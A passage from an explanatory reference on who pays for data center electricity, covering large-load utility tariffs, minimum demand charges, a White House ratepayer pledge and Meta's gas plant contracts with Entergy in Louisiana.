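The commission took up the proposal in a proceeding it had opened in 2020, after a heat wave strained the state's power supply. Utility Dive expected the commission to evaluate the idea, model scenarios and invite public comment before deciding whether to adopt it. It is unclear when the commission will rule, or whether it would use both Microsoft's tariff and NV Energy's standard agreement or only one of them.

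### Do signers oppose rules that would bind them?

Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the Utility Reform Network, which represents California's utility customers, said the technology companies signing the pledge were also "opposing efforts at the state level to force them to deliver." *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* (Boak and Daly, 2026) reported that the industry opposed California legislation to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers.

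A company can support the principle and still object to a particular bill, perhaps because the company would pay for equipment that others use, or because the bill also covers water or labor. The charge is strongest where a bill would do little more than write the pledge's terms into law, and weaker where it would add new obligations. Freedman was speaking about technology companies, so his criticism does not necessarily apply to every developer on the list.

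The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, supported the original, broader version of the Ratepayer Protection Act in the House but objected when the committee narrowed it to data centers. Its president, Josh Levi, told States Newsroom that the changes "single out the data center industry" and leave households exposed to the costs of growth in other industries.

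He had a point, because if a steel mill and a data center each need a $50 million substation, households face the same cost from either one. Florida's law and NV Energy's proposed agreement both cover large customers of any kind, so equal treatment need not weaken protection for households. The coalition's support for the broader bill is also some evidence that it does not oppose all binding rules, although that bill would only have required states to consider a standard.

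Data centers, however, account for much more of the expected growth than steel mills do, as the connection requests in Texas show. They can also apply to several utilities at once more easily than a factory that has to be near a port or its suppliers. Lawmakers may reasonably start with the industry that poses most of the risk, as Oregon did when it required a separate customer class for data centers. Unequal treatment would be a poor reason to reject such a law if the practical alternative was no law.

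Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice, who claims that state law already bars the cost shift, also told Downs that "data centers are paying their way." But a general ban on unfair rates does not specify how much collateral a commission should demand from a developer's subsidiary. Neuman (2026), in *AI data centers*, reported for NPR that it is also hard to establish whether data centers are paying their way.

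Microsoft's request in Nevada is hard to reconcile with Hedger's argument. Jordan Weiszhaar, who works on the company's data center energy strategy, called the tariff a first step in turning the principle of "paying our way" into "a practical, enforceable model." If existing law already provided such a model, Microsoft would have had little reason to ask for a new rule.

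## Large-load tariffs and how they work

The rule Microsoft proposed in Nevada is a version of the large-load tariff, a set of published terms that a utility commission approves only for customers above a specified size. Most states now have such a tariff or are considering one. Utility Dive reported in March 2026 that state regulators had approved 29 in 2025, about twice as many as in the previous seven years combined. The nonprofit Smart Electric Power Alliance counts 104 approved and proposed tariffs and service rules in its explainer *What is a large load tariff*.

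### How a tariff differs from a rate, a contract and a law

A factory usually buys power under an ordinary industrial rate. It pays for energy, measured in kilowatt-hours, and for demand, the most power it draws at any one time in the month, measured in kilowatts. The demand charge covers much of the cost of plants and wires, because a utility has to build enough of them to meet the peak. This works well when each customer is small relative to the system. If one factory closes, growth elsewhere soon uses the capacity built for it, but a utility that loses a data center drawing as much power as a city may wait much longer for new demand to replace it.

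A large-load tariff sets conditions as well as a price, and many of those conditions predate the tariffs. An analyst quoted in Latitude Media's *The unsettled landscape of large load tariffs* said utilities had always asked very large customers for collateral, and that the new tariffs strengthen such terms and make them explicit.

A special contract can contain the same conditions, but the utility negotiates it with one customer, and parts of it may be confidential. A tariff is public and offers the same terms to every customer that qualifies, which makes it harder for a developer to get a private discount by threatening to build in another state. The customer still signs a contract, called an electric service agreement, but the tariff sets its main terms.

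State laws, such as Florida's, mostly leave the specific figures to a tariff, but Oregon's law sets a minimum contract length itself. A commission can also approve a tariff at a utility's request, as Ohio's did.

### The main terms

Most large-load tariffs combine some or all of these terms:

| Term | What it requires | Risk it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Customers above a set number of megawatts must accept the tariff | A very large customer connecting on terms meant for a small one |
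| Separate customer class | The commission works out what these customers cost to serve, apart from everyone else | Households or factories paying part of a data center's share |
| Upfront payment | The customer pays for its own connection before the utility builds it | Equipment for a project that never opens |
| Contract length | The customer commits to a minimum number of years | Early departure |
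| Ramp schedule | The customer's contracted power rises in set steps | A slow start that leaves reserved power idle |
| Minimum demand charge | The customer pays for a set share of its contracted power, used or not | A data center much less busy than its owner forecast |
| Collateral | The customer provides cash, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee | Bankruptcy |
| Exit fee | The customer pays to leave or shrink before the contract ends | Departure by a customer that can still pay |

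The terms depend on one another. A long contract with a developer's subsidiary may be worth little more than the collateral if the subsidiary goes bankrupt. A minimum demand charge gives little protection if the underlying rate is too low, which was the objection to Duke's plan. Upfront payment reduces the need for the other terms because the utility already has the money, but works only for equipment the utility can trace to one site.

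A ramp schedule helps both sides. Developers install servers in stages, so a data center that owed its full minimum from the day it opened would pay for power it could not yet use. But if the utility let developers increase their use at any pace, a developer could reserve 300 megawatts, use only 50 for years, and keep other customers from connecting.

### How the minimum bill works

The minimum demand charge changes how the utility calculates the demand it bills for:

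*billed demand = the larger of actual demand and (minimum share × contracted demand)*

In a hypothetical example, a data center contracts for 300 megawatts, and the utility charges $12 a month for each kilowatt of demand. The tariff requires the data center to pay for at least 85% of its contracted capacity. That is 255 megawatts, or 255,000 kilowatts, so its minimum demand charge is $3.06 million a month.

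Suppose the data center never draws more than 120 megawatts. Without the minimum, it would pay only $1.44 million a month, $1.62 million less. If the utility had already built enough to supply 300 megawatts and recovered the lost $1.62 million from 600,000 households, each would pay $2.70 a month, or about $32 a year. In practice, the commission would probably wait until the next rate case and spread the shortfall across businesses as well, so households would pay somewhat less.

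The minimum has no effect on a busy data center. If this one drew 280 megawatts, it would pay for 280 megawatts, or $3.36 million. Energy charges are separate and depend on actual use, since the utility doesn't burn fuel for power the data center doesn't draw.

### Which terms are spreading

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, and the consultancy Brattle surveyed 55 large-load tariffs and similar frameworks in 2026, updating the Department of Energy's *Electricity Rate Designs for Large Loads* (2025). They chose the 55 from 264 filings that the data company Halcyon had collected by mid-August and looked for 18 design elements (Martucci, 2026, *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*). They called eight elements established because more than two-thirds of the tariffs contained them.

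The established terms listed in the American Public Power Association's summary of the survey include size thresholds, minimum contract lengths, minimum billed demand, collateral and direct assignment of costs, which means charging a customer for equipment built for it. Newer tariffs increasingly add ramp schedules, exit fees and a requirement that the utility study a project before agreeing to serve it. Some also have "hold-harmless" provisions, which are meant to show that existing customers are not subsidizing the new ones.

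The size threshold for these tariffs ranges from 0.3 megawatts, which would cover many ordinary businesses, to 150 megawatts. The median minimum contract is 12 years in tariffs that utilities have proposed since 2025, compared with five years in earlier ones.

Exit fees are becoming more common. RMI, a clean energy research group, found them in 31 of the 65 tariffs it reviewed. Only 12 let a customer transfer part of its contracted power, and the payments that go with it, to another customer.

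Tri-State Generation and Transmission Association, which supplies power to rural cooperatives in the West, examined a smaller group of 11 tariffs when it designed its own. According to EUCI, a utility training company, the tariffs on average required a 14-year contract and a minimum bill based on 80% of contracted demand. The average exit fee was five years of minimum bills, and the average collateral was seven years of minimum bills.

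These surveys count what utilities have written, and many of the tariffs are too new for anyone to know how they affect bills. Experts told Utility Dive in March that it was too soon to judge whether the tariffs were working as intended. The counts still help a commission see whether a utility's proposed tariff is unusually weak. In May 2026, two months before Montana's governor signed the pledge, Berkeley Lab (2026) briefed the state's legislators on how tariffs can reduce the financial risks that data centers create for utilities.

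### AEP Ohio's tariff

AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio in 2023 because its transmission lines could not bring in enough power. The following May, it asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for a tariff. PUCO (2025) describes two rival settlements in the case. Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data center business, the Data Center Coalition and a manufacturers' group signed one. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents households, signed the other.

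The commission adopted the second in July 2025. The technology companies had pushed for shorter contracts and more flexible ramps, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. All three signed the White House pledge eight months after they lost. They had been willing to accept a milder data center tariff in Ohio, and the pledge did not require them to settle how strict such terms should be.

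AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, the utility's guide for applicants, sets a threshold of 25 megawatts. A customer can take up to four years to reach its full contracted power, with successive minimums of 50%, 65%, 80% and 90%. The contract then runs for eight more years, for a total of up to 12.

The minimum share rises with size. A customer that contracts for up to 75 megawatts pays for at least 15 megawatts plus 85% of anything above 25. A larger customer pays for at least 57.5 megawatts plus everything above 75, but the minimum never exceeds 85% of the total. That cap takes over at about 117 megawatts, so the formula works out like this:

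| Contracted demand | Minimum billed demand | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|
| 26 MW | 15.85 MW | 61% |
| 50 MW | 36.25 MW | 72.5% |
| 75 MW | 57.5 MW | 77% |
| 100 MW | 82.5 MW | 82.5% |
| 300 MW | 255 MW | 85% |

Past use can raise the bill further, because a customer pays for at least 85% of its highest billed demand in the previous 11 months. If a 50-megawatt data center has run at full power in that period, its minimum rises from 36.25 to 42.5 megawatts.

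Under these terms, the hypothetical 300-megawatt data center with a four-year ramp would owe at least $398 million in demand charges over 12 years and have to provide collateral for half of that, about $199 million, at signing. A customer is exempt from the collateral requirement only if it has high credit ratings from both S&P and Moody's and holds more than ten times the required collateral in cash. A parent company can qualify on its subsidiary's behalf, but it must also sign the contract. These rules prevent a developer from leaving AEP Ohio with only a claim against a subsidiary that has no assets.

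The data center could not pay to leave the contract until five years after the ramp. The exit fee would then be 36 months of minimum charges, or about $110 million. Three years of the contract would remain at that point, so leaving would cost as much as staying and using no power. Paying the fee would settle the debt and release the capacity.

An exit fee helps households only if the utility does not keep it as profit. Under the settlement quoted by Power Magazine, AEP Ohio must record exit fees and any collateral it collects as a liability that accrues interest. It must also propose to the commission what to do with the money.

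A company that wants to reduce its data center's contracted power can instead transfer up to 25% of it to another data center. The two companies must attest that no money changed hands beyond the costs of the transfer. This requirement discourages developers from reserving grid capacity in order to sell it.

### What happened to AEP Ohio's queue

Before the tariff, AEP Ohio had more than 30,000 megawatts of requests from data centers. Once the tariff took effect, developers had 45 days to pay for a study of their projects, and they paid for studies of 36 sites totaling 13,023 megawatts. By February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts, New Project Media reported, which was less than a fifth of the amount originally requested.

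The first drop is good evidence that many of the requests were speculative or duplicates. A study cost at most $100,000, which is trivial for a developer planning to spend billions, and an applicant needed only to own, lease or hold an option on the land. A company unwilling to meet these requirements probably had no firm project.

The second drop is harder to interpret because the contracts came with a long wait as well as large financial commitments. In a letter to customers, AEP Ohio (2025) said it could not reliably serve any of the 36 sites until a new high-voltage line from Indiana was ready, around the end of 2031. Some sites would have to wait until about 2033. A serious developer might have been willing to accept every term of the tariff but gone to a utility that could connect it sooner.

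Either way, AEP Ohio has less reason to build for data centers that may never open. The company now uses the smaller number in planning with PJM. AEP had already tried to make its forecasts more cautious, describing in a PJM filing how it counted only customers that controlled land and were ready to sign, and only the share of their demand that the tariff required them to pay for. A higher minimum therefore makes a forecast more reliable and protects revenue.

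The tariff did not eliminate errors in the demand forecasts. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association said in *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026) that commission staff had found AEP Ohio counting some data center demand more than once when it proposed new transmission charges, and that the company had accepted corrected numbers. The association opposes the tariff, but such double counting could raise costs for the factories it represents.

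The manufacturers and other large energy users have challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court. They argue that AEP Ohio should not single out one industry and that its 30,000-megawatt queue was "speculation and conjecture," according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). The collapse of the queue supports their criticism of that number, but it also supports AEP Ohio's case for making developers commit money before it builds. Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the Consumers' Counsel defended the tariff in a brief filed on 24 March 2026. If the court overturns the commission's order, the terms of the signed contracts could be disputed.

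### Tariffs in Indiana, Kentucky, Oklahoma and the Tennessee Valley

Indiana Michigan Power, which has the same parent company as AEP Ohio, has terms for large customers that are similar in form. The customer pays for at least 80% of its contracted demand or of its highest billed demand in the past year, whichever is greater, according to Lam, Grove and Sergici (2025), in *Fast-Tracking the Future*. The terms apply to loads of at least 70 megawatts at a single site, or 150 megawatts across several of a company's sites. Lindemann (2026), in the presentation *Database of Emerging Large-Load Tariffs (DELTa)*, lists a five-year ramp and collateral based on the customer's credit rating.

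Kentucky Power, another sister company, has a stricter minimum of 90%. RMI reports that it also requires new customers of 150 megawatts or more to sign a 20-year contract. At the hypothetical price of $12 per kilowatt, an idle 300-megawatt data center would owe $2.88 million a month in Indiana, $3.06 million in Ohio and $3.24 million in Kentucky.

All three utilities and their parent signed the pledge. The pledge did not protect their customers equally, because each state's commission approved different terms. For example, a company with a single 50-megawatt data center falls under the special terms in Ohio but not in Indiana.

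When Oklahoma Gas & Electric joined the pledge, it cited a tariff that was still a proposal and so did not bind any data center. Oklahoma's commissioners can tighten or loosen the terms of such a proposal, or reject it. A large customer that connected before they decided would do so under existing rates or a separate contract.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility that supplies Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states, sets its rates through its own board and does not need a state commission's approval. In November 2026 it was promoting a $1.7 billion data center deal under a new large-load tariff (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*).

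Whether the deal protects TVA's other customers depends on how much power the data center uses and what TVA has to build, not just on the size of the deal. If the data center paid $1.7 billion over 15 years, for example, that would be about $113 million a year, which might or might not be enough. TVA was also planning a new 1.5-gigawatt gas plant. If it builds such a plant partly for data centers, their contracts will have to cover a fair share of its cost to protect households, including in the years after a contract expires.

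### Data centers just below the threshold

A 24-megawatt data center can avoid AEP Ohio's tariff. One such project poses a small risk, but ten could use as much power as a 240-megawatt site, which would have to sign a 12-year contract.

The simplest way to avoid a tariff's size threshold is to split one project into several smaller ones. AEP Ohio applies its tariff to buildings at a single location if together they exceed 25 megawatts. It also combines the new data centers of affiliated companies when it calculates the minimum demand charge. Lindemann reports that Pennsylvania's proposed model tariff has a similar safeguard, with thresholds of 50 megawatts for one site and 100 for several combined. Neither rule would cover unrelated developers whose separate sites each fall below the threshold.

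AEP Ohio's sliding minimum also gives developers less reason to stay below the 25-megawatt threshold. Just above it, the minimum is about 60% of contracted demand. The minimum under the previous tariff was 60% according to AEP's filing and 65% according to Vorys, a law firm, so crossing the threshold hardly changes this part of the bill. A developer that stays below it mainly avoids the long contract and the collateral.

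A utility can't simply set a very low threshold for a tariff that covers every kind of customer, because hospitals and small factories would then have to post collateral too. Ohio could more easily set its threshold at 25 megawatts because its tariff covers only data centers. Martucci reports that the average threshold has risen since early 2025, so new tariffs may leave more mid-sized data centers on ordinary terms.

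### Contracts shorter than the life of the equipment

Contracts have grown longer, but most still end well before customers finish paying for the equipment. In the invented example from the start of this reference, a utility spends $400 million on an upgrade and recovers the money over 40 years. When a 12-year contract ends, $280 million remains to be recovered. Even after 20 years, the length that Kentucky Power requires and Texas regulators have proposed, half the cost is still in the rate base.

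*Large load tariffs*, by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, judged the contracts under 20 tariffs far too short because utilities often recover the cost of plants and transmission lines over 20 to 30 years.

The utility may still recover the remaining cost. A data center with a working grid connection may well renew its contract, and if it doesn't, the utility can use the line to serve another customer. AEP Ohio requires three years' notice from a customer leaving after its first term, which gives the utility time to find a replacement. The risk of a loss is greatest for equipment built at a remote site, or when many data centers leave at once.

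A commission could remove most of the risk by recovering the cost over the length of the contract. The data center would then pay about $33 million a year in depreciation on the hypothetical upgrade for 12 years, instead of $10 million a year for 40 years. A developer confident of staying for decades would object to paying so quickly, but a longer contract would lower its yearly cost and protect households nearly as well.

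### New plants that everyone uses

*Large Loads* (Frick and Lam, 2025) describes three ways to charge a large customer for plants that also serve others: assign it the cost of particular plants, charge it the system's average cost, or charge it the cost of adding more supply.

Suppose a utility's existing plants serve 2,700 megawatts and cost $270 million a year, or $100 per kilowatt. A data center needs another 300 megawatts, so the utility builds a plant that costs $54 million a year.

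With average pricing, all customers share the $324 million total at $108 per kilowatt. The data center pays $32.4 million, and everyone else pays $21.6 million more than before. With an 85% minimum, the data center would owe about $27.5 million even if it used nothing, which is about half of the new plant's $54 million cost. If the utility assigns the plant directly to the data center, the data center pays the full $54 million and other customers pay no more than before.

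Charging for the cost of added supply also gives $54 million here. The result would differ if the utility built a larger plant than the data center needed, or could serve the data center with spare capacity from an existing plant.

Average pricing is defensible because utilities normally charge a new suburb or factory the same rate as existing customers, even if they had to build a plant to serve it, and because long-standing customers have no special right to the cheaper old plants. But a single data center can add as much demand as many years of ordinary growth, so it raises other people's bills more, and the increase is easier to trace.

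Kansas regulators approved a compromise for the utility Evergy that adds 10% to what data centers pay, according to Latitude Media. With the invented figures, adding 10% to the average price would raise the data center's payment to about $35.6 million, still $18 million short of the plant's cost. Wood Mackenzie found that the charges in the 20 tariffs it examined would not cover the cost of new power plants, especially efficient gas plants.

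AEP Ohio's tariff does not address this problem because the company owns no power plants. The company told customers in a letter that it did not study whether the 36 sites would raise wholesale power prices.

### Data centers that signed before the tariff

More than two-thirds of AEP Ohio's contracted data center demand is not covered by the new tariff. The company had signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts before the tariff took effect, New Project Media reported, compared with 5,642 megawatts under the tariff. The earlier contracts stay on the old terms unless the data center expands by more than 25 megawatts.

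The developers had a reasonable claim to this exemption, since they chose their sites and raised money based on the terms available then. Changing the terms afterward could make lenders wary of financing projects in Ohio. But AEP Ohio may still be building lines for some of these data centers, and a site that opens half empty costs other customers the same amount whether its owner signed in 2024 or 2026.

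The exemption may not last, as AEP Ohio warns that the status of existing data centers could change in its rate case. A commission can usually revise utility rates for everyone in a class, unlike the price in a fixed-price private contract. The effect of losing the exemption would depend partly on when it happened. A later minimum would mainly affect data centers that fall short of it, since one that runs at full size from the start already pays for the demand it uses.

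### How the terms carry out the pledge

In the pledge's second commitment, companies promise to pay for all the new delivery infrastructure their data centers need. A tariff's upfront payment largely meets this commitment for a substation or line that serves one site. AEP Ohio's customers must also reimburse all construction costs if they cancel a project or delay it by more than 12 months.

All 36 sites need the new line from Indiana, but each customer's reimbursement agreement covers only the local work for its own site. AEP Ohio's data centers will help pay for regional lines through their monthly transmission charges, but other customers will pay too, under a PJM formula that Ohio's commission cannot change.

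Under the third commitment, a company agrees to negotiate separate rates and pay for dedicated power and infrastructure whether or not it uses them. A separate customer class, a minimum demand charge and a long contract turn this commitment into an enforceable obligation to pay. Collateral, which the pledge doesn't mention, makes payment more likely.

A minimum of 85% is less than the pledge promises. If the hypothetical 300-megawatt data center used no power, it would pay for 255 megawatts and leave the other 45, worth $540,000 a month, unpaid. Utilities have some reason to allow this, because customers rarely all reach their peaks at once, so the utility may not need to build for every contracted megawatt. That reasoning is much weaker for a line or plant built for a single data center, where only a 100% minimum or payment in advance would match the pledge's wording.

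Ohio's regulators have since extended their protections to purchases of power. On 5 August 2026 the commission ordered data centers to give 180 days' notice before returning from a private supplier to AEP Ohio's default service. AEP Ohio will then buy their power separately and charge them the entire cost, so that a sudden return does not raise the price for households on the same service. PUCO (2026) quotes the commission's chair, Jenifer French, as saying that the order builds on the commission's separate rate classes for data centers and on "the commitments under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge." The order came two weeks after Governor Mike DeWine's name appeared on the pledge, but the docket number, 26-113, suggests the case began early in the year.

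## Bringing new power and signing special contracts

AEP Ohio's tariff does not cover the cost of power plants, because the utility owns none. In the pledge's first commitment, companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" the new power their data centers need and to pay its full cost. Where the local utility owns plants, a company can keep this promise through a special contract that charges it for particular plants.

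### Three ways to add supply

A company can put a power plant on the data center's site, buy power from a new plant elsewhere, or pay the utility to build and run one. The usual terms are below, though a contract can change any of them.

| | Plant on the data center's site | Purchase from a new plant elsewhere | Utility-owned plant paid for by contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The data center company or a supplier it hires | An independent power company | The utility |
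| Construction overruns | The data center company or its supplier | The power company, if the price is fixed | The data center if its charges follow the actual cost; otherwise other customers or the utility's shareholders |
| Fuel | The data center company | Depends on the contract; wind and solar have none | Often all the utility's customers, through a shared fuel charge |
| After the contract ends | The owner bears any remaining cost | The power company has to find another buyer | Other customers may pay the remaining cost, but they also get the power |

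An on-site plant keeps most costs away from other customers. If construction runs over budget or the price of gas doubles, the data center company or its supplier pays. But a data center that relies on the grid when its own turbines fail needs the utility to keep backup capacity ready, and other customers may pay for that capacity if the utility doesn't charge the data center for it. On-site gas plants also compete with utilities for fuel and turbines, and Perkins Coie notes that the pledge does not address price increases from that competition.

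When a company buys power from a plant elsewhere, the plant feeds the grid and the data center draws from the grid, so it matters when the plant produces power. Suppose a 300-megawatt data center buys enough solar power to match its use over a year. On a winter evening the solar farm produces nothing, and the utility still has to supply 300 megawatts. Unless the company also pays for that supply, other customers may bear part of the cost.

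Households face the most financial risk when a utility owns the plant, because commissions normally let utilities recover prudent costs from their customers. El Paso Electric's plant for Meta carries less of this risk, at least while it stays off the wider grid.

### What makes supply additive

The pledge requires companies to get their power from "new or otherwise additive power plants," because extra supply protects other customers from higher prices. In a hypothetical region with 10,000 megawatts of power plants and a peak demand of 9,600 megawatts, a 300-megawatt data center opens and contracts for the whole output of an existing 300-megawatt plant. The company has contracted for as much power as it uses, but the region's peak demand has risen to 9,900 megawatts while supply is still 10,000. The margin has shrunk from 400 megawatts to 100, which can raise prices for everyone. If the company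 had paid for a new 300-megawatt plant, the margin would still be 400.

The most sensible test is whether the power would have been available without the technology company's money. A closed nuclear reactor passes if it restarts because a company agrees to buy its output. An existing plant that would have kept running anyway fails, and an upgrade to one counts only for the megawatts it adds. A plant already under construction is harder to judge. If a bank financed the rest of the work because of the contract, the company added supply, but if the owner would have finished the plant anyway, the company only took power that someone else could have bought. Perkins Coie says contracts with plants under construction and nuclear restarts may both arguably qualify under the pledge.

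A new plant may also open late. If a data center opens two years before the plant built for it, the data center uses existing supply in the meantime.

### When customers may not buy their own power

In many states a data center company cannot buy power directly from a wind farm, because only the local utility may sell electricity to customers in its territory. Even an on-site plant can raise legal problems if another company owns it and sells the power to the data center. Jeff Dennis of the Electricity Customer Alliance told NOTUS that having data centers bring their own power had been harder to work out than other parts of the pledge. Utilities disagree about allowing it, so he wanted to see how those that signed would carry it out.

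Utilities have a financial reason to object, since they earn a return on plants they build but generally not on power a customer buys from someone else. Their better argument is that they plan the system for everyone, and if their largest customers buy elsewhere, they have to spread their fixed costs over the customers who remain.

One compromise is for the utility to buy power on the data center's behalf. Under the settlement that Louisiana's utility commission approved for Meta's data center, Entergy Louisiana may procure 1,500 megawatts of solar power and designate it for Meta. Entergy still chooses the supplier, and Meta cannot bypass it to find a cheaper one. A utility could sign the pledge, insist on controlling all new supply and still say that data centers were paying for their power.

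### The White House's seven examples

The seven arrangements that the White House credited to the pledge on 23 July were these:

| State | Companies | What the White House claimed | Period given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | DTE Energy with Google and Oracle | Billions in projected savings; the technology companies cover their full energy and capacity costs | None |
| Indiana | NiSource with Amazon and Alphabet | At least $1.4 billion returned to customers | 15 years |
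| Georgia | Southern Company | A freeze on base rates and more than $1.7 billion in savings | Freeze runs through 2029 |
| Mississippi | Entergy with Amazon | Roughly $2 billion in customer benefits | None |
| Wisconsin | Alliant Energy with QTS and other developers | Developers cover all the energy and infrastructure costs of their sites | Five-year rate freeze |
| Louisiana | Entergy with Meta | Meta pays all the costs to connect its data center | None |
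| Texas | Crusoe | A 900-megawatt campus runs entirely on its own gas plant and batteries | Not applicable |

The White House did not identify who had calculated the savings, say whether a commission or consumer advocate had tested the figures, or date the agreements. Developers, however, joined the pledge only in July, so Crusoe's plant and Alliant's agreement with QTS cannot have resulted from those developers signing it. Louisiana approved the plants for Meta's first data center more than six months before Meta signed. Amazon, Google and Oracle signed in March, so their deals in Michigan, Indiana and Mississippi could in principle have resulted from the pledge.

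The Indiana figure is the most informative because it has both an amount and a period, which works out to about $93 million a year. Michigan's "billions" has no period, so it could mean a large yearly saving or a small one over several decades.

Entergy's $2 billion in Mississippi includes "full coverage of new transmission and related costs." If Amazon pays for a line that the utility would not otherwise have built, other customers avoid a cost that existed only because of Amazon. The pledge promises this, but avoiding that cost does not lower their bills.

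Two of the examples are rate freezes. The White House says Southern's is worth over $100 a year to a typical household, and a data center's payments can help a utility afford a freeze. But base rates usually exclude fuel, and when a freeze ends, the utility may ask to recover the remaining cost of plants it built during the freeze. A freeze therefore doesn't show that data centers have paid for the plants they need. In Wisconsin, the promise that developers will cover everything also depends on whether a developer like QTS can keep paying after a tenant leaves.

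Crusoe's plant in Abilene is the simplest case. The company supplies its own power on site, so no utility has to add a plant to its rate base for the campus. Few data centers are likely to copy the arrangement completely because most developers prefer a grid connection.

### Meta's two contracts in Louisiana

Meta is building a very large data center campus in Richland Parish in northern Louisiana. Entergy Louisiana plans ten gas plants to power it, under two contracts with Meta subsidiaries.

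| | Three-plant contract | Seven-plant contract |
|---|---|---|
| Gas capacity | 2,262 megawatts | 5,278 megawatts |
| Estimated cost of the plants | $3.2 billion at approval | $12.9 billion |
| Contract length | 15 years | 20 years |
| Life of the plants | About 30 years | Entergy would recover the cost of four over 20 years and of three over 32 |
| Meta subsidiary | Laidley | Evest |
| Commission decision | Approved in August 2025 | Vote due on 16 December 2026 |

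Entergy applied to build the first three plants in October 2024. It reached a settlement with Walmart, the Sierra Club, a renewable energy association and the staff of the Louisiana Public Service Commission. The commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025) record a 4 to 1 vote in favor. Commissioner Foster Campbell, who made the motion, said the settlement imposed "numerous protective conditions" while bringing investment to one of the state's poorest regions.

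The opponents included about 28 industrial companies, among them Dow and ExxonMobil, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). They warned that the data center would raise Entergy's electricity needs in Louisiana by roughly 30% and create "unprecedented risk" for other customers. Larry Hand, an Entergy vice president, expected the net effect on a household's monthly bill to be "plus or minus one dollar or so."

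The commission's consultants said Meta's minimum bill would cover "100% of the cost of these three new generators." Entergy had said Meta was paying a "substantial portion" of the plants' cost, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn't Want Louisianans to Know How Expensive this Gas Project Could*. Both descriptions could be accurate, because Meta can cover all of the plants' yearly costs during its 15-year contract without covering their full cost. If Entergy recovered the $3.2 billion evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion would remain when the contract ended.

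Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), which contains the settlement, treats the plants as resources for all of the utility's customers. Entergy is entitled to a reasonable chance to recover its prudent spending on them. If Meta left after 15 years, other customers would take on the remaining cost of the plants, which could run for another 15 years. That might suit a growing state, but it would be expensive if demand for power had fallen.

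There would also be a gap if Meta left before then, because the contract's termination fee does not cover the project's full cost. The commission's staff and Entergy could not get Meta to agree to a fee that did. Meta has guaranteed its subsidiary's contract, which offers more protection than the subsidiary's promise alone.

Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents opponents of the plants, argues that Meta's financing deal for the data center gives the company considerable freedom to leave after four years. Meta might still have to pay Entergy if it left, because the power contract is separate. Earthjustice reported that opponents asked the commission in early 2026 to investigate the financing deal and that the commission declined.

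Meta also pays in advance for several substations and for the lines that connect its site. The settlement keeps these out of the rate base. But it lets Entergy recover the cost of a new 60-mile transmission line through its general rates, so other customers will help pay for it. The White House claimed only that Meta would pay all the costs "to connect" the data center, which does not include this line.

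### The seven-plant contract

The seven-plant contract runs five years longer. Paul Arbaje of the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the groups opposing the plants before the Public Service Commission, sets out the terms in *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks to Entergy's* (2026). The commission voted 4-1 in April 2026 to speed up its review, with a final vote due in December, according to WBRZ's *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track Entergy's proposal*.

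Meta would owe minimum charges that include the yearly capital cost of the plants, Entergy's return, fixed operating costs, taxes and insurance. Entergy estimates that customers will have paid off about 75% of the cost of the plants and batteries by the end of the contract. If Meta does not renew, other customers could have to pay the remaining quarter, roughly $3.4 billion.

If Meta leaves early, Entergy can ask to keep the plants and charge other customers for the remaining cost. Regulators allow it a return of about 9.7% on such investments, which gives it a reason to do so. Arbaje argues that Entergy's shareholders should bear part of this risk, to encourage the company to pursue Meta for the money.

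The minimum charge does not cover fuel. Entergy recovers fuel costs, along with some maintenance and the cost of reserving space on gas pipelines, through a charge that all customers pay according to how much power they use. If a pipeline reservation costs $40 million a year and a data center uses 40% of the utility's power, the data center pays $16 million. If it then halves its use while everyone else's stays the same, its share falls to 25%, or $10 million. The reservation still costs $40 million, so other customers pay the extra $6 million.

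Other customers would also pay more if gas prices rose. *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026), by the energy research group IEEFA, argues that the ten plants would make the region more dependent on the volatile gas market for decades. Even a data center that paid for all its own fuel could raise gas prices for others by increasing demand.

Construction costs are another concern, since the estimate for the first phase of the project rose from $3.9 billion to $4.4 billion in May 2026, before any of the seven additional plants had approval. In November, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval for seven* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that one of the first three plants was over its original budget. Households' share of any overrun depends on whether Meta's charges rise with it and whether the commission finds the extra spending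 prudent.

### The Cottonwood purchase

Entergy also wants to buy Cottonwood, an existing 1,263-megawatt gas plant in Texas, to serve its Louisiana customers. Walton reported in July that one analyst considered the deal "increasingly in doubt" (*Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant*, 2026). A consultant had found that the purchase could add $8 or more to the average customer's monthly bill (Axios, *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise*, 2026).

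The main dispute was whether Entergy needed the plant because of Meta. Phillip May, the utility's president, said "no single customer" was driving the purchase and pointed to a 2023 plan that forecast a shortage starting in 2027. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission's staff, agreed that Entergy would eventually need more power but called the size and timing of Meta's demand "the principal drivers of the near-term shortfall."

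Meta then agreed to pay $331 million to reduce the cost to others, as described by Mckendry (2026), in *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal*. The settlement, filed on 4 December, has two parts:

- Laidley would pay $238 million toward Westlake, a different plant that Entergy is building in Louisiana. This would shrink the amount on which other customers owe Entergy a return.
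- The seller would cut Cottonwood's price by $100 million and recover $93 million of that by charging more for equipment for Meta's second data center. Evest would pay the higher price through its electric bills.

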